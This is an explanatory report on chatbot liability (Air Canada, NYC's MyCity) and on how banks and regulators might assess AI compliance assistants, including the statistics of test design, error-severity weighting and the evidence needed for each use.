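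The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistakes came from a customer's claim against Air Canada. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. It refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the argument is unlikely to succeed elsewhere, since a chatbot is not a legal person and has no money.

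A bank that is fined may be able to recover the money from the vendor, depending on the contract. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of €100,000, the bank would bear €9.9 million of a €10 million fine. Insurance may not cover the loss either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that standard policies leave significant gaps. It also cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though that growth started from a very low base and isn't specific to compliance tools.

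### New York City's chatbot

Public bodies have had the same problem. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners (Associated Press, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). In March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and The City reported that businesses would break the law if they followed some of its answers.

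New York City's chatbot told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, describes how the chatbot presented information about tips and then drew the wrong conclusion. The chatbot also told a shop owner that the shop could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law forbids this. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* reports that it also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

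New York City knew about the Air Canada incident. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, who brought it up on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." After the errors became public, Mayor Eric Adams admitted the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online.

The chatbot stayed there for almost two years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. A spokesperson confirmed that the city planned to take it down, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the reporting on it. VICE describes the chatbot as discontinued.

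The city paid for the chatbot, but the businesses that used it took most of the legal risk, because the rules on tips and cash apply to them. The city could probably have found these errors before launch by asking the chatbot the questions business owners ask. If one answer in ten was wrong, 30 randomly chosen questions would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, which someone who knew the law could have spotted.

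### What financial supervisors ask

US banking regulators have guidance on how banks should test and control their models, but it doesn't cover AI assistants. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised this guidance in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which would include a credit score. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and says the agencies will ask for information about them.

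Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring it. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI. This fits the US Government Accountability Office's 2025 finding that supervisors mainly oversee AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations.

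In those examinations, supervisors have asked about client data, vendors and their subcontractors, and contingency plans. They have also asked whether a bank can shut down an AI system. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) attributes this account to a Reuters report with unnamed sources, who said the questions were only meant to improve the regulators' understanding. None of these questions would reveal whether an assistant leaves duties out of its answers.

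In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026) released a framework that helps state examiners assess AI at banks and other state-licensed financial firms. Unlike the federal model-risk guidance, it covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

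In November the OCC (2026) published its own framework for examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

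According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but it may make it harder to identify how a requirement applies. Under the framework, the bank may document what the system is and isn't for, both before deployment and after a material change. It may also monitor rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events suits compliance answers because one missed report can matter more than many good answers.

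All of this is optional. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) stresses that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But banks typically follow such documents closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, also relies on its existing rules. Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and in a 2024 notice FINRA reminded firms that its rules still apply to their use of generative AI. The unsigned compilation *What Regulators Expect for AI in Financial Services* concludes that FINRA and four other US bodies all expect written AI policies, board-level oversight and named people who are accountable.

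The Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The regulators' concern is serious disruption to banks and markets, not wrong answers. The EU's AI Act probably adds few requirements for a compliance assistant, because its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law but not ones that do the same for a bank's staff.

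In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. In a speech reprinted in *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, discussed the Financial Stability Board's draft of international sound practices, which the board plans to finish in 2026. Bowman also favours lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI, according to the headline of Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*.

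| Document | Status | What it means for a compliance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and DORA | Binding | The bank remains responsible for notifications and reports |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokers | The firm must supervise work that staff do with AI |
| UK rules on senior managers | Binding | A manager may have to show that reasonable steps were taken |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Guidance | Excludes generative AI |
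| CSBS framework, September 2026 | Resource for examiners | Examiners may ask about it and classify its risk |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Resource for examiners | Stricter controls for uses with worse consequences |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Guidance | Would cover generative AI |

### Designing the test

The bank should start with questions its staff have asked. It can draw a random sample from emails and tickets sent to the compliance department over the past year. The vendor shouldn't see the questions before the test, because it could adjust the product to answer them.

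Two experts should then answer each question separately, without seeing the assistant's answer. Each should list the duties that apply, the provisions behind them and the date for which the answer is correct. They should then compare lists and settle their differences. If the assistant later names a duty that neither expert listed, they should look it up before marking it wrong.

The sample also needs questions whose answers are not in the collection, questions that rest on a false premise and questions that leave out a necessary fact. Staff may have asked too few of these, so the experts can write more and report the results separately. The ordinary questions show whether the assistant declines to answer too often.

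Errors differ too much in their consequences for a simple count. The experts could agree on a scale such as this one before they see any answers:

| Severity | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The right article but the wrong paragraph, with no effect on the advice | 1 |
| Serious | An unnecessary letter to every customer | 20 |
| Critical | A missed report, or an exemption that doesn't exist | 500 |

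Suppose one assistant makes 12 minor errors in 300 answers and another makes three critical ones. The second has a quarter as many errors but a weighted total of 1,500, compared with 12 for the first. The weights are rough guesses, so the bank should set a separate limit on critical errors. Otherwise an assistant could make up for a missed report by getting many paragraph numbers right.

The bank should run the same questions without the retrieved passages, because in one test that did this, the automatic score barely fell. The bank's comparison will be more informative because experts mark the answers. If the model does almost as well from memory, the test is little evidence of how it will handle a rule that changes next month. Questions about recently amended rules would test that directly.

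The bank also has to compare the assistant with how its officers answer questions now. It could give each question to two officers of similar experience, only one of whom uses the assistant, and have the experts mark both answers without knowing which officer used it. Each officer should use the assistant for half the questions, so that a particularly good officer doesn't distort the result.

Even a large test may not settle the comparison. Suppose that out of 300 questions, there are 15 on which only the officer without the assistant makes a critical error, and six on which only the officer with it does. On the other 279, either both make a critical error or neither does. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

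Finally, the bank has to repeat the test when the assistant or the rules change. A new model, prompt or search method can affect any answer, so it requires a full retest. To catch unannounced updates, the bank should rerun a small fixed set of questions every week and investigate any change in the answers. When a rule changes, the experts have to correct the affected reference answers and add questions about the new rule and the transition to it. Each full retest also needs fresh questions, because once developers have used a question to fix the assistant, a correct answer to it is no longer evidence of how the assistant will handle new ones.

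### How many questions are enough?

An assistant that makes no errors in a short test may still make many in use. If the true rate of critical errors is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bank can work out the error rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the bank tests *n* answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

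| Questions answered without a critical error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a firm needs at least 299 test questions, all answered correctly. The AI Act challenge by Virgolin and colleagues had 110 questions, so even a perfect score would only have shown a rate below 2.7%.

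A critical error rate of 1% may also be too high. If staff ask 2,000 questions a year, 1% means 20 critical errors. The bank should decide how many critical errors it could tolerate in a year and calculate the maximum rate from that.

With one critical error, the bank needs 473 questions to show a rate under 1%, and with two it needs 628. The bank has to choose the number of questions in advance. Suppose it plans 299 questions, finds one error, and then extends the test to 473, hoping to find no more. Under this plan, an assistant with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

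A good assistant can also fail the test. If its true rate of critical errors is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without one. A bank that expects an error rate near its limit therefore needs a longer test that allows a few errors.

These figures assume the questions are independent. If the bank takes 60 real questions and has a language model rewrite each one five ways, it has 300 questions, but the assistant will often get all five versions right or all five wrong. If that always happened, the 300 questions would provide no more evidence than 60, and the limit would be 4.9%.

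The formula also assumes that the markers notice every error. If they catch only half of the critical ones, finding none in 300 answers shows that the critical error rate is below 2%, not 1%. LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions, so experts should do the marking even though it's expensive. If two experts each spend an hour on every question, 300 questions take 600 hours.

A random sample may also contain few of the most dangerous questions. If 5% of staff questions concern incident reports, a sample of 300 has about 15 of them, and even if all 15 answers are correct, the bank can conclude only that the error rate on such questions is below 18%. The bank should test extra questions of this kind and report the result separately, because simply adding them to the overall average would give them more weight than their share of everyday questions.

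### How much evidence each use needs

An assistant may be good enough to find a rule but not to act on it. The OCC distinguishes between drafting help and an agent that initiates transactions, which suggests setting the standard by how the answer will be used.

| Use | What the bank should measure | Evidence it might require |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a rule | How often the assistant finds every relevant provision, in the version in force | At least as good as the present search tool on about 100 questions |
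| Drafting an analysis | Critical errors that remain after an officer's review | No critical errors in about 300 reviewed answers, and no worse than present practice |
| Acting without review | Critical errors in what the assistant does or fails to do | No critical errors in about 3,000 cases, or narrow limits on what it can do |

When an officer uses the assistant only to locate rules, a false lead wastes a few minutes, but the officer still reads the rule. The bank can accept weaker evidence as long as the officer also searches elsewhere. With 100 questions, a full-coverage rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, enough to detect a much worse search tool. If officers start to treat the assistant's list as complete, an omission becomes a missed duty, and the bank needs the stronger evidence in the next row.

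When officers check the assistant's drafts, the bank has to test the officer and the assistant together. If 4% of drafts contain a critical error and the officer misses half of those errors, 2% of the finished answers still contain one. Half is only a guess based on experiments in other fields, and the bank's officers may miss more or fewer. They will also probably be more careful during a test than in ordinary work, so the bank could keep planting a few known errors in everyday drafts, with the officers' prior agreement, and correct any they miss before anyone acts on the answer.

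An assistant that acts without review is the hardest to justify, such as one that decides an incident isn't major and closes the file. Suppose the bank has 1,000 incidents a year and can tolerate one wrongly closed file, a rate of 0.1%. To show that the assistant meets this rate, the bank would need about 3,000 cases without a critical error. It could collect them safely by having the assistant make decisions that nobody acts on while staff work as before, but this would take three years, and both the rules and the model would change in that time.

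Checking answers after staff have used them is a weak substitute for checking them first. For example, someone who reviews a sample of closed files every week can't prevent a missed four-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster explains that the OCC's framework distinguishes a person who approves an output before anyone uses it from one who monitors the system and can intervene.

The bank can instead limit what the assistant does alone. For example, it could let the assistant escalate an incident to an officer immediately, but never close one. A wrong escalation wastes some of the officer's time. An incident that the assistant fails to escalate stays in the ordinary queue, where staff would have dealt with it anyway. The bank then mainly has to show that the assistant doesn't raise so many false alarms that officers start to ignore its escalations. It could find this out from a few weeks of use.
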